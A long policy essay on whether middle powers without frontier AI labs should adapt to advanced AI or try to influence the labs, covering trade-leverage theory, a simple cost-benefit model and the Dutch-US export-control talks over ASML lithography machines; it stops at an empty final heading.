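# When states without frontier AI labs should adapt to advanced AI rather than try to steer it

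## What do steering and adapting mean for a state with no frontier lab?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. At present, every frontier lab is based in the United States or China. Their models are used nearly everywhere, including in the hospitals, banks and armies of countries whose governments had no part in building them and have little influence over the companies that did. Such a government can steer, by trying to influence what the labs do, or adapt, by preparing its own country for the results. Most governments do some of both, and the difficulty is deciding how much effort to give each.

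Steering means trying to change how others build and release frontier models, including how fast and under what safeguards. The clearest legal example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones, including evaluation, on the makers of models that carry what the Act calls systemic risk. These duties are meant to change how companies outside the EU work, including those in California. Such laws are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found no binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models anywhere outside the EU.

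Adaptation means changing a state's own institutions, economy and defences so that a given AI capability does less harm and more good at home. For example, a health ministry might keep an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) on domestic servers so that hospitals can carry on if a foreign supplier cuts them off. This doesn't change the foreign model, but it reduces the harm from losing access to it. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, recommends fallbacks of this kind. Such losses of access do happen. In June 2026, an American export-control directive led the US lab Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users. Preparing for shocks like that is the part of adaptation called resilience. The rest is slower work, such as retraining officials or deciding whom to tax once software does what employees used to do.

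Steering works only if someone abroad agrees to do something they otherwise would not have done. Adaptation is easier because it mostly needs money and competent administrators at home, though many states would struggle to provide even those.

A law about AI can be adaptation, such as a rule on how a hospital may use a chatbot, or steering, such as a rule on which capabilities the chatbot's maker must keep out of the model. By that distinction, most of what governments outside the United States and China have written as AI governance is already adaptation. The prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected address uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as capabilities, and the duties fall mostly on the firms and agencies that deploy, buy or host AI. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law.

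The states in question are usually called "middle powers", though Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, finds no agreed definition or list of members today. Patrick traces the term to the sixteenth-century diplomat Giovanni Botero, who meant a state strong enough to stand without help. Hardly any country would meet that definition in AI. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the label after the Second World War to claim a role in the United Nations. For AI, the useful definition is a state or bloc that has no frontier lab but has enough wealth, industry or diplomatic weight to have choices about the technology. Schwab and colleagues use a broader definition that includes Kenya and Nigeria because of their lawmaking.

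### How much of AI the United States and China hold

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is the easiest input to measure. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data from the research organisation Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, even counting the chips that China makes for itself. All other countries together have a little under a fifth. The American share is still growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. Earlier strength in scientific supercomputing has not helped much. Germany, Japan and France were leaders in it, but by May 2025 they were marginal in the large chip clusters used for AI, according to Epoch AI.

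Even that last fifth probably overstates how much compute the rest of the world controls, because these figures count chips by location, not by who controls them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and some of their data centres are in other countries. A host government can tax these data centres or cut off their power, but it can't decide what runs inside them.

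The count of leading models follows a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. Curators can judge a model notable for its technical advance, historical significance or citations, so the list includes many models that were never at the frontier. It also changes as curators add to it. South Korea's science ministry, whose figures Brookings repeats, counts 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea in the same year. When models are weighted by training compute, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total on Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch's data.

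Money shows the largest gap between countries, but it is also the least reliable measure. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in the United States in 2025 at $285.9 billion. Brookings cites $12.4 billion for China from the same Stanford index but warns that this leaves out much of the funding that the Chinese state directs, so the true gap is surely smaller than the reported twenty-three-fold difference. The gap between either country and a typical third country is harder to dismiss. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven large AI computing centres, with about €30 billion in planned public and private funding. Brookings compares that with the more than $700 billion that five American companies expect to spend on infrastructure in 2026 alone.

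However, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026 on the comparison in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), even though Chinese labs had roughly a tenth of the world's recent compute. This suggests that other states have two sources of strong models to choose from, which matters a good deal for adaptation. It is weaker evidence that another state could get as close as China did, because dozens of governments and the American cloud companies divide the remaining fifth of the compute, while China's tenth belongs to one country.

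Mistral, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, are borderline cases. Both train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues don't count them as frontier labs because their estimated training compute falls below 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier models. Any such line is a bit arbitrary, but this one is meant to separate states that can regulate at the point where a frontier model gets its capabilities from states that can't. It classifies France and Canada correctly, since France, for example, can regulate Mistral closely and still have no say over the models that worry it most.

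Britain belongs with the states that have no frontier lab of their own, though it has better access to one than most of them do. Google DeepMind is based in London and trains frontier models, so a test that looked only at a lab's own headquarters would make Britain a frontier state. DeepMind's owner is American, however, and Stanford HAI counts its research under Google. British ministers can meet the researchers and tax their salaries, but the parent company in California has the final say on training or releasing a model.

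### Three positions that "smaller" hides

Countries without a frontier AI lab have little else in common, so advice that suits one can be useless to another. People often call them all the smaller or weaker states in AI.

Some states without a frontier lab make things that the labs cannot do without, so they have something to withhold. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. South Korea makes the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, Japan supplies materials and production equipment, and the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print the circuits. These states also depend on foreign suppliers. Noetra, a Japanese venture developing models for robots and factories, plans to run on about 27,500 processors from the American firm Nvidia. Brookings describes the dependence as mutual and advises against using it to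 apply pressure.

No stage of advanced chipmaking depends on Canada or Australia, so if they want a lab to change its behaviour they have to offer or refuse something else, such as access to their customers, or rely on persuasion. But they are rich, with good universities and working bureaucracies, so their means of adapting are as good as anyone's.

Some poorer states have few specialists, little compute and thin public services, yet the case for adaptation usually assumes that a state has something to adapt. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) limits its argument to middle powers, which have functioning economies and bureaucracies to transform, and sets the least developed nations apart because they lack these. Despite their low capacity, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found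 in their sample. Yet no African state took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, and Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only after the text was finished.

The boundaries between these positions are rough. The EU falls into two of them because the Netherlands, which has a lithography industry, shares a single market and the AI Act with member states that have no chip industry. Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members, don't fit neatly into any of them.

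### The question before AI

In *Lilliputians' Dilemmas*, a review essay on books about alliances and small powers, Robert Keohane (1969) sorted states by what they can do to the international system. Some can determine it, some can influence it, some can affect it, and the rest can only adjust to it. A later article, *The Foreign Policies of Small States*, cites Keohane for a related definition that doesn't depend on population or territory. Under that definition, a small state has limited capacity to influence a great power's security interests or to defend itself against an equally motivated great power.

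Keohane's scheme gives a plausible first sorting of states in AI. The United States and China determine how the technology develops, the EU may influence it through the size of its market, Taiwan and South Korea can affect it through chips, and most other states adjust. But Keohane ranked states by their weight in the system as a whole, and in AI a state's rank depends on the layer. Taiwan, for example, is indispensable in chip fabrication but nearly absent from model building. The scheme also covers only states, while private companies decide much of what a government might want to steer. These companies answer to customers and investors as well as to the US or Chinese government. That gives outsiders another way to influence them, though a powerful government may take a company's side.

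A low rank also doesn't determine what a state can get. *Small States, Great Power?*, a more recent article, traces the influence of small states to three sources: a relationship with a great power, a coalition with other states, and a particular asset of their own.

Most current advice to governments draws on one or another of these, or gives up on influence as the main aim. The Foundation for American Innovation takes the adapt-first position that middle powers should put their effort into absorbing frontier AI into government and the economy, because they can still compete there. The analyst Anton Leicht goes further and, according to Schwab and colleagues, regards domestic rules meant to constrain frontier development as counterproductive. Those who would build leverage first want a state to become hard to replace, so that others lose something by ignoring it. *How middle powers can weather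 US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) includes this approach among the four routes it recommends: specialising in part of the AI supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other states, and hedging among suppliers. Advocates of coalitions think that states can do together what none can do alone, but they disagree about the members. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes a grouping of democracies around AI infrastructure, while Brookings looks to Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool their industrial strengths. Some governments want a model of their own despite the cost; South Korea, for example, is publicly supporting a contest among domestic consortia.

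Nearly all of these proposals use the phrase "sovereign AI", which can mean anything from a local data centre to a home-built model. Chatham House uses it to mean a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its interests, which covers both steering and adapting.

Some policies serve both steering and adapting. For example, a government institute that tests advanced models might learn before a release that a new model can break into the control systems of water utilities. If the institute warns the utilities, it is helping the country adapt. If it persuades the lab to add a safeguard before the release, it is steering. Both uses rely on the same staff and test, but only steering needs the lab to cooperate. Most such bodies also have the least authority to steer, since almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues examined lacks the power to act on what it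 finds. A domestic data centre can also serve both purposes, because it can keep public services running when a foreign supplier withdraws and might one day give the country some leverage in a negotiation.

This overlap makes the choice between steering and adapting less stark, but states still face it. Some policies serve only one aim, such as a diplomatic campaign to limit AI training or a retraining scheme for clerks. These policies draw on the same budget, and often on the same few officials who understand the technology.

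## When can a weaker state's demands carry weight?

A frontier lab may accept a foreign government's request because the request is sensible and easy to meet. Otherwise, the government needs leverage, meaning that the lab, or the state behind it, would lose something by refusing. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1940s about when a weaker state has leverage over a stronger one. They mostly had oil, grain and bank payments in mind, but their arguments apply fairly well to chips and models.

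### What unequal dependence is worth

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman studied trade between large and small countries, such as Nazi Germany and its suppliers in eastern Europe. Both sides gain from such trade, but ending it usually hurts the small country far more, because it has fewer other places to sell. Hirschman concluded that the large country can use this to extract political favours, and that this power arises from ordinary trade, whether or not anyone planned it. On this view, leverage belongs to whichever side could more easily do without the other, which leaves most countries that get their AI from California in a weak position.

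Trade figures alone don't readily show how easily a country could do without an import. In *Interdependence in World Politics*, the opening chapter of a book first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is the cost that an outside change imposes before a country has altered its policies, and vulnerability is the cost that remains afterwards. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but if one can switch to domestic energy at moderate cost, it is much less vulnerable. Likewise, the United States imported about 85% of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but the power this gave exporters depended on how long a substitute would take and what it would cost.

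The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 shows why the distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability matters. The directive required a licence only for foreign users, but Anthropic couldn't quickly tell them from domestic ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. These users were highly sensitive to the withdrawal, but their vulnerability depends on how well they could have managed with other models after some months of adjustment, and we can't judge that from the withdrawal alone. The same test applies to anything a weaker state might withhold from the United States. A large market share gives it little leverage if American firms could find another source within a few months.

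Weaker states sometimes win even when the imbalance favours the other side. According to Keohane and Nye, the weaker state may care more about the issue or be less divided at home. The United States failed to coerce North Vietnam, for example, and Canada could press its advantage in oil and gas exports without fearing American military force. These advantages probably help less with frontier AI. A small state may care intensely about how labs train their models, but Washington also cares a great deal because it sees AI as central to its rivalry with China.

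*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) makes a more basic objection. It uses bargaining theory to argue that unequal dependence doesn't by itself produce political influence. A seller with something a buyer badly needs can already profit by charging a high price. If the seller also wants a political favour, it has to offer something in return, such as a discount, and the buyer will agree only if the discount is worth more to it than refusing the favour. Whether such a swap is possible doesn't depend on which side needs the other more. A large country that already sets its tariffs to get the most out of its trade therefore can't also use that trade to gain influence.

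This result assumes two bargainers who know everything about each other, and, as the paper acknowledges, governments and markets may value the same trade differently. But it still contains good practical advice. A weaker state should ask for things that matter a lot to it and that the other side can grant with little sacrifice. Early access for government testers might qualify, but a halt to training almost certainly doesn't.

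### Control of a hub

Hirschman's account concerns pairs of countries, whereas Farrell and Newman (2019) study the networks that carry money, information and goods, and argue that these tend to become centralised. Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, because each new member made the service more useful to the others and harder to leave. Its founders wanted an efficient replacement for the telex, but they also created a central point that governments could use to put pressure on the rest of the world.

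A state with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. Both are forms of weaponised interdependence, which *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

To use a hub on its territory as leverage, a state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's owners. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet. With SWIFT, it could do both as long as its allies agreed. Where several states share control of the hubs, they may have to act together. Farrell and Newman think only the United States, the European Union and,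 increasingly, China benefit much from this kind of power, though others may be able to disrupt it.

Frontier labs now look somewhat like hubs of this kind, and the June directive shows that Washington has the legal means to shut foreigners out. Even if a middle power has a hub of its own, another government may also claim jurisdiction over it. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States applies its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software, so a machine built in Europe can be subject to American law.

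Hubs also don't last forever. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on international communications infrastructure, and Germany responded to Britain's control of submarine cables by trying to develop wireless. Any state that uses a chokepoint gives its targets a reason to build around it, so a country with only one may be able to make serious use of it only once.

### Threats that the other side believes

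A state can hold something valuable and still fail to convince anyone that it would withhold it. If a country's richest company depends on one product, a threat to stop exporting that product looks like a bluff, because carrying it out would ruin the company. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) considers threats like this, which the threatener would rather not carry out, and proposes visibly giving up some freedom of choice in advance. An American president negotiating over tariffs is in a stronger position if Congress has fixed the terms by law and won't meet again in time to change them. Leaders can get a similar effect by publicly promising their own voters never to concede.

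A government can also split a large threat into small ones. If a donor threatens to cut off all foreign aid over some misuse of funds, the recipient may not believe it, because the cut would hurt both sides so much. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe, and after one or two cuts the recipient knows that further misuse will bring more. A state that exports chipmaking materials could do something similar by delaying a few licences at a time. These tactics risk deadlock if the other side cannot give way either.

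The purpose of a threat makes a large difference. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling separates deterrence, which aims to stop someone from starting something, from what he calls compellence, which aims to make them act. To deter, a state announces its response and waits. To compel, it usually has to begin the punishment and keep it up until the other side gives in, so it must be able to tolerate the punishment itself for that long. The state also needs to set a deadline, say clearly how much it wants, and give some assurance that the pressure will stop once it gets it. In June 1945, for example, President Truman wanted French troops out of a valley in northern Italy, and he told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they left. The French depended completely on those supplies, so Truman could have waited much longer than de Gaulle, and the troops left.

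Most steering is compellence, because a government that wants a lab to add a safeguard or delay a release is asking it to change what it is doing. Deterring Washington from cutting off a country's access to AI models should be easier, because the country would only have to make its response known in advance. So a chokepoint might help protect a state's own supply of AI even if it's useless for changing how the labs build it. Proposals for gaining leverage over AI often fail to distinguish between these two aims.

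### Three conditions for a usable chokepoint

Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, turns these ideas into a test. Dylan formerly led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, and interviewed former American and Dutch officials about their talks on restricting exports of chipmaking machines to China. The conclusion is that a middle power needs all of the following before control of a chokepoint gives it real leverage:

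1. The stronger state cannot easily replace the asset.
2. The stronger state loses more than the weaker one if supply stops.
3. The weaker state can survive retaliation, at least for as long as the dispute lasts.

Schelling would not have accepted that a threat must always hurt its target more than whoever carries it out. A driver in a new car can threaten to smash an old one, and the threat may work if the other driver believes it, even though the new car is worth more. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a lecture on credible commitments, sets out to disprove the general claim that credible threats must meet this requirement.

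This seems logically right, but the comparison is still a decent rule of thumb for middle powers, because they would mostly be trying to compel and would have to endure the stoppage themselves. A better question is which side can bear its own losses for longer. The larger economy usually can, because the same monetary loss is a smaller share of its income.

Surviving retaliation is likely to be the hardest part. The stronger state can escalate in the same field, for example by withholding components for the weaker state's product, or retaliate in another, such as finance or defence. Farrell and Newman open with a financial example. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, it restored sanctions that applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in America. The French finance minister complained that the United States was not the world's economic policeman,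 but America's central place in global finance still gave the sanctions force. A country that relies on American payment systems, cloud services and troops has a lot to lose in a quarrel about AI.

A state that fails this test may still have some influence without threatening anyone. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that the United States and China cannot reliably check each other's AI capabilities or promises, which leaves room for technically able states to certify and audit. Tran's cases are South Korea, Singapore and India. Either superpower can ignore a certificate it dislikes, so this influence is probably weak, but it is also unlikely to provoke retaliation.

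### A rough model of the choice

Some simple arithmetic shows how these considerations bear on a budget. Suppose a government can spend a fixed sum on either steering or adaptation. The expected benefits, measured in losses avoided, are:

Steering = k × e × L − q × R

Adaptation = a × p × L

Here p is the probability of some AI-related harm, and L is the loss the country would suffer at home if it occurred. For adaptation, a is the share of L that preparation would avert. For steering, k is the chance that the leverage works, and e is the fall in p if it does. The chance of retaliation is q, and the damage it would do is R.

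The numbers in this example are invented. Let L be 1,000 in any unit, p be 0.2, a be 0.1, e be 0.1, q be 0.3 and R be 30. Successful steering would therefore cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and preparation would avert a tenth of the damage. Assume that a state acting alone has a 5% chance of success and a coalition has a 40% chance.

| Case (invented numbers) | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation averts 10% of the loss | 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 | 20 |
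| A lone state steers | 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 30 | −4 |
| A coalition steers | 0.4 × 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 30 | 31 |
| Adaptation averts only 2% of the loss | 0.02 × 0.2 × 1,000 | 4 |
| A lone state steers and nobody retaliates | 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 | 5 |

With the initial values, a lone state does best by adapting, and trying to steer leaves it worse off than doing nothing. A coalition does better by steering. Steering is better than adapting when its chance of success is above 29%. Between 9% and 29%, steering is better than doing nothing but worse than adapting.

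The last two rows reverse the ranking for the lone state. If preparation does little good and a request provokes no retaliation, making the request is slightly better. This could apply to a poor country whose public services are too limited to carry out much adaptation, or to a rich one that has already taken the cheap precautions. The first money spent on preparation surely averts more harm than the last, so few governments should put everything into either preparation or requests.

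The coalition row is too favorable. It leaves out the work of assembling members and the chance that one will defect, and it assumes that retaliation would hurt a coalition member no more than a lone state. The model also treats k and e as independent, but in practice one tends to fall as the other rises. A lab, or the government behind it, is especially likely to refuse a demand large enough to cut the risk in half.

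High stakes alone don't favour steering. If nobody retaliates, L appears in both formulas and cancels out, leaving a comparison between k × e and a × p. In the lone state's case that is 0.005 against 0.02, so adaptation wins by a factor of four whether the possible loss is a thousand or a billion. Someone who thinks AI is too dangerous for a small country to just adapt needs a further premise. It could be that preparation fails against the very worst harms, so that a is close to zero, or that losses abroad count too.

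### Whose losses count

Successful steering lowers the risk for everyone, while a backup system in Oslo mostly protects Norway. Suppose the lone state counts the whole world's losses, which come to 100,000, a hundred times its own. Steering is then worth 0.05 × 0.1 × 100,000 − 9, or 491, and adaptation is still worth 20. Steering becomes the better choice once the world's losses exceed 5,800, less than six times the loss at home.

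This explains part of the disagreement over what middle powers should do. An adviser to a finance ministry and a campaigner worried about humanity as a whole could agree on every probability in the model and still give opposite advice, without either being mistaken, because the campaigner counts a much larger loss. Governments answer to their own voters, but many also spend money on foreign aid and pandemic surveillance, so they give losses abroad some weight.

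This argument for steering has limits. Some adaptation also helps other countries, for instance when a government publishes the software it wrote to defend its own networks. Counting the whole world's losses also magnifies the harm from mistakes. If foreign pressure moved development from a careful lab to a careless one, e would be negative and everyone would bear the harm.

States that share a danger can still disagree about what to do. Keohane and Nye point out that conflicts of interest would disappear only if everyone depended on the system in danger, every country were significantly vulnerable, and there were only one solution, with no room to argue about who pays. They think these conditions are rarely all met at once.

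### How preparation adds to leverage

So far the model treats adaptation and steering as alternatives, but adaptation can make steering safer. If a country has prepared well enough to reduce the damage from retaliation from 30 to 10, the value of the lone state's attempt at steering rises from −4 to 2. Preparation probably raises k as well, since a threat is more believable when the country making it could withstand retaliation. If the chance of success doubled to 10%, steering would be worth 7. That is still well below the 20 from adaptation, so the lone state should prepare first, after which it can make demands that were not worth making before.

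Hirschman called a version of this idea the supply effect of trade. A commentary on interest.co.nz describes it as stockpiling resources and trading with reliable partners so that foreigners have less leverage over the country, and cites today's stockpiles of rare earths as an example. For AI, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access, domestic hardware for running models, open-weight models as a hedge, pooled regional capacity and better basic cybersecurity.

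These measures mainly protect against the loss of a foreign model. They wouldn't help much against retaliation through tariffs or defence, so a government has to work out which kind it would face. Adaptation also slightly reduces the loss that steering can prevent. Once preparation has averted a tenth of the loss, a successful demand protects 900 at home instead of 1,000. With these numbers, the gain from less damaging retaliation is much larger than that reduction.

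### How far the climate comparison goes

Climate economists have long studied a similar choice between mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions) and adaptation. If a country that produces 0.5% of the world's emissions and suffers 0.5% of the damage halves its emissions, the world total falls by 0.25%. Assuming that damage falls in proportion, the country avoids 0.25% of its own losses and pays the whole cost, while 99.5% of the benefit goes to others. If it builds a sea wall, it keeps nearly all of the benefit. A small emitter that considers only its own interest will therefore mostly adapt. This is why economists expect too little mitigation without an international agreement, and why anyone who counts the whole world's losses will want more of it.

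All of that resembles the choice over AI, but a small state can do less about AI by itself. Even a tiny emitter can cut its own emissions, which is sure to have some effect, though a very small one. In the model's terms, k is close to 1 and e is minute. A country without a frontier lab has no frontier training to cut. It has to change somebody else's decision, so k is small, though e might be large because so few companies are involved. One lab's decision could matter more than a small country's entire emissions, but a rival lab that carries on could also cancel it out. The risk of retaliation differs too, because countries don't face sanctions for measures such as insulating houses.

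Small and middling emitters have also influenced other countries by making clean technology cheaper. Germany's subsidies for solar power, for example, helped to lower the price of panels for everyone, and other countries then bought them for their own reasons. The equivalent in AI might be a safety technique that a publicly funded laboratory develops and the frontier labs adopt because it makes their products better. The state funding the work would need no leverage over those labs, but the technique would have to be cheap enough for competing companies to use.

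Adapting to AI may also be harder than adapting to climate change. Sea levels rise over decades, so engineers can use forecasts to plan sea walls. New AI capabilities can arrive within months, before a ministry has finished preparing for the previous ones, and some possible harms may be too severe to adapt to.

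## Does control of a part of the chip supply chain give leverage?

Among states without a frontier lab, those that control a step in chipmaking seem most likely to have leverage over AI. The labs need enormous numbers of chips, and some steps in making them depend on just one or two firms in the world. Several of these firms are outside the United States and China. The Netherlands has the strongest position because it is home to the lithography company ASML. From 2022 to 2024, its government negotiated with Washington over ASML's exports, which provides a real test of whether such control gives leverage.

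### Who holds which step

American firms such as Nvidia design most AI chips, using software that is also mostly American. A factory then builds the circuit on a silicon wafer, one layer at a time. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, which is coated in photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens where the light falls. Washing removes the soft parts, and a corrosive chemical etches the pattern into the silicon.

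Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and, according to Dylan, can make chips from the 40-nanometre generation down to the 7-nanometre one. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and make chips of the 5-nanometre generation and below. A factory without EUV can print finer patterns with a DUV machine by printing the same layer several times, though the think tank ORF Middle East notes that this takes longer, costs more and causes more defects. Because of this workaround, the US government also worries about DUV sales to China.

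ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. All of the most advanced AI chips depend on EUV technology (VerWey, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, 2024). In each machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce light that almost every material absorbs, so mirrors have to carry it to the wafer. A machine costs between $150 million and $400 million (AEI, *The Lithography Loophole*, 2026). ASML has one rival in DUV immersion machines, Japan's Nikon.

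Other countries control related steps in the supply chain. The German firm Zeiss is the only supplier of the EUV mirrors. Three Japanese companies, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, dominate photoresist, and Tokyo Electron makes other chipmaking tools. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the chips, and South Korea supplies memory.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that the tightness of a chokepoint also depends on how much stock customers hold and how long they need to approve a new supplier. ASML would be very hard to replace. Dylan cites estimates that developing EUV cost tens of billions of dollars, and customers also rely on ASML engineers whose skills come only from experience. Canon has spent years trying to stamp circuits onto wafers instead of printing them with light, but the stamps wear out. According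 to ORF Middle East, China had a prototype EUV machine by December 2025, but it was not ready for commercial use.

### Why American law reaches a Dutch machine

ASML's monopoly has American roots. Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, and Intel set up a consortium to continue it. Trade tensions kept the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon out, while ASML received a licence to make EUV machines and later bought its American competitor, Silicon Valley Group. According to Dylan, the light source still comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego and wafer inspection tools from San Jose, and the company's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut.

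American export controls can reach such a machine in two ways. The first is the de minimis rule, under which a foreign product is normally covered only if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of its value. Washington can set that threshold at zero for particular goods. The second is the foreign direct product rule, which can cover even a machine with no American parts if it derives from American technology.

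In 2020 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to chips made for the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, even though TSMC's factories were in Taiwan. A firm that ignored such a rule could lose its American suppliers and customers. ASML, for example, couldn't replace the light source it gets from San Diego quickly enough to matter in a dispute.

### The talks of 2022–2024

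American officials began lobbying the Dutch government in 2018 to stop sales of ASML's most advanced machines, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*. The Dutch government withdrew the export licence for EUV machines bound for China in 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House. Later talks were about DUV machines, which ASML was still selling freely to China.

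In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of eleven types of American-made chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to do the same. President Biden raised the immersion machines with Rutte at the White House in January 2023, and later that month Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, concluded a deal with the Dutch, to which Japan was also a party. Neither the American nor the Dutch government published it. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* warned that even the eventual Dutch regulations might not reveal everything. A ministry can decide to refuse most licence applications without changing a published rule.

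The Dutch rules of June 2023 required a licence to export immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is the alignment error between one layer of a chip and the layer below, so a lower figure is better. The rules covered ASML's three best DUV models, but the government could still allow exports. In September it issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024, and according to reports cited by Dylan, 21 DUV machines were sent to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

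In October 2023, the United States extended its export controls to immersion lithography machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres if they were going to factories making advanced chips. It set the de minimis threshold for these machines at zero, so any amount of controlled US content brought them under US rules. The Dutch government had chosen not to control these older models, so the United States was claiming authority over Dutch products against Dutch policy. In January 2024, the Dutch government revoked export licences for two of the more advanced models.

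In September 2024, the Dutch government began requiring licences for the same older machines. This ended the American claim over them and let Dutch officials decide on the applications again, but the Netherlands had regained that authority by adopting roughly the policy Washington wanted. A final American package in December 2024 used the foreign direct product rule to control shipments of ASML machines from third countries, but exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

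### What the Dutch gained

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argue for what they call sovereignty through indispensability. According to Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, they reason that if Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced lithography out of China, Europe has a form of leverage.

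The order of events gives this view some support. The American controls of October 2022 hurt American toolmakers first, Lam Research most. They also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, the American official in charge of export controls, publicly called the measures a "down payment". ASML then had about a year to sell to China between the January deal and the end of the licences. Even the American extension may have suited the Dutch government, since ministers could tell Beijing that they were acting under pressure.

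Dylan's interviews with former officials support the view that the Dutch would not have imposed the controls when they did without American pressure. They also undercut much of the evidence for leverage. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, including the months before the Dutch rules took effect. The United States would not have imposed its own controls in 2022 unless it expected them to slow China's chipmaking. And the Dutch government withdrew ASML's temporary licences soon after American officials learned how many machines the company was shipping under them.

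The former American officials held back the foreign direct product rule mainly because Biden had promised to repair alliances and they valued voluntary cooperation. None of them named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason. One called the rule a "pistol on the table", and several said they should have moved faster.

This is good evidence about how Washington saw the talks, but it comes from a preview of a forthcoming paper, and Dylan gives neither the number of interviews nor the full answers. Former officials also have a reason to remember their restraint as generosity, because it sounds better than caution. Still, if a Dutch threat had worried them, at least one would probably have mentioned it. Some did say they worried that allies would design American components out of their products. That would take years, but it would permanently weaken the American rule, so the Dutch might earn more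 respect by slowly replacing American parts than by threatening to stop shipments.

The Dutch could have withheld two things. The first was their cooperation against China, which is the subject of the Bruegel argument. Washington could largely do without it because it had the foreign direct product rule. The second was machines for TSMC, Intel and the other chipmakers that supply American customers. Withholding those would have hurt the United States badly, but it would also have ruined ASML's business, and Washington could have cut off ASML's supply of American parts in return. Of Dylan's [three conditions](), only the lack of a substitute clearly held.

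ASML's interests also differed from its government's. The size of the company's sales to China surprised Dutch ministers, and one American official recalled that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, blamed the ministers when Washington complained. A state that hopes to use a private company as leverage needs to know what the company is doing. But the interviewees credited the Dutch with a small, technically able team of officials and with Rutte's personal attention, which probably helped them with the details.

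The European Union can't easily take over the bargaining either. Export control is a national power under EU law, and Casteels observes that the US government prefers to deal with one European government at a time. In a Leiden University thesis, van Veen proposes that a company like ASML adds to a small state's own power but reduces the power it gets from acting with other states.

### The MATCH Act

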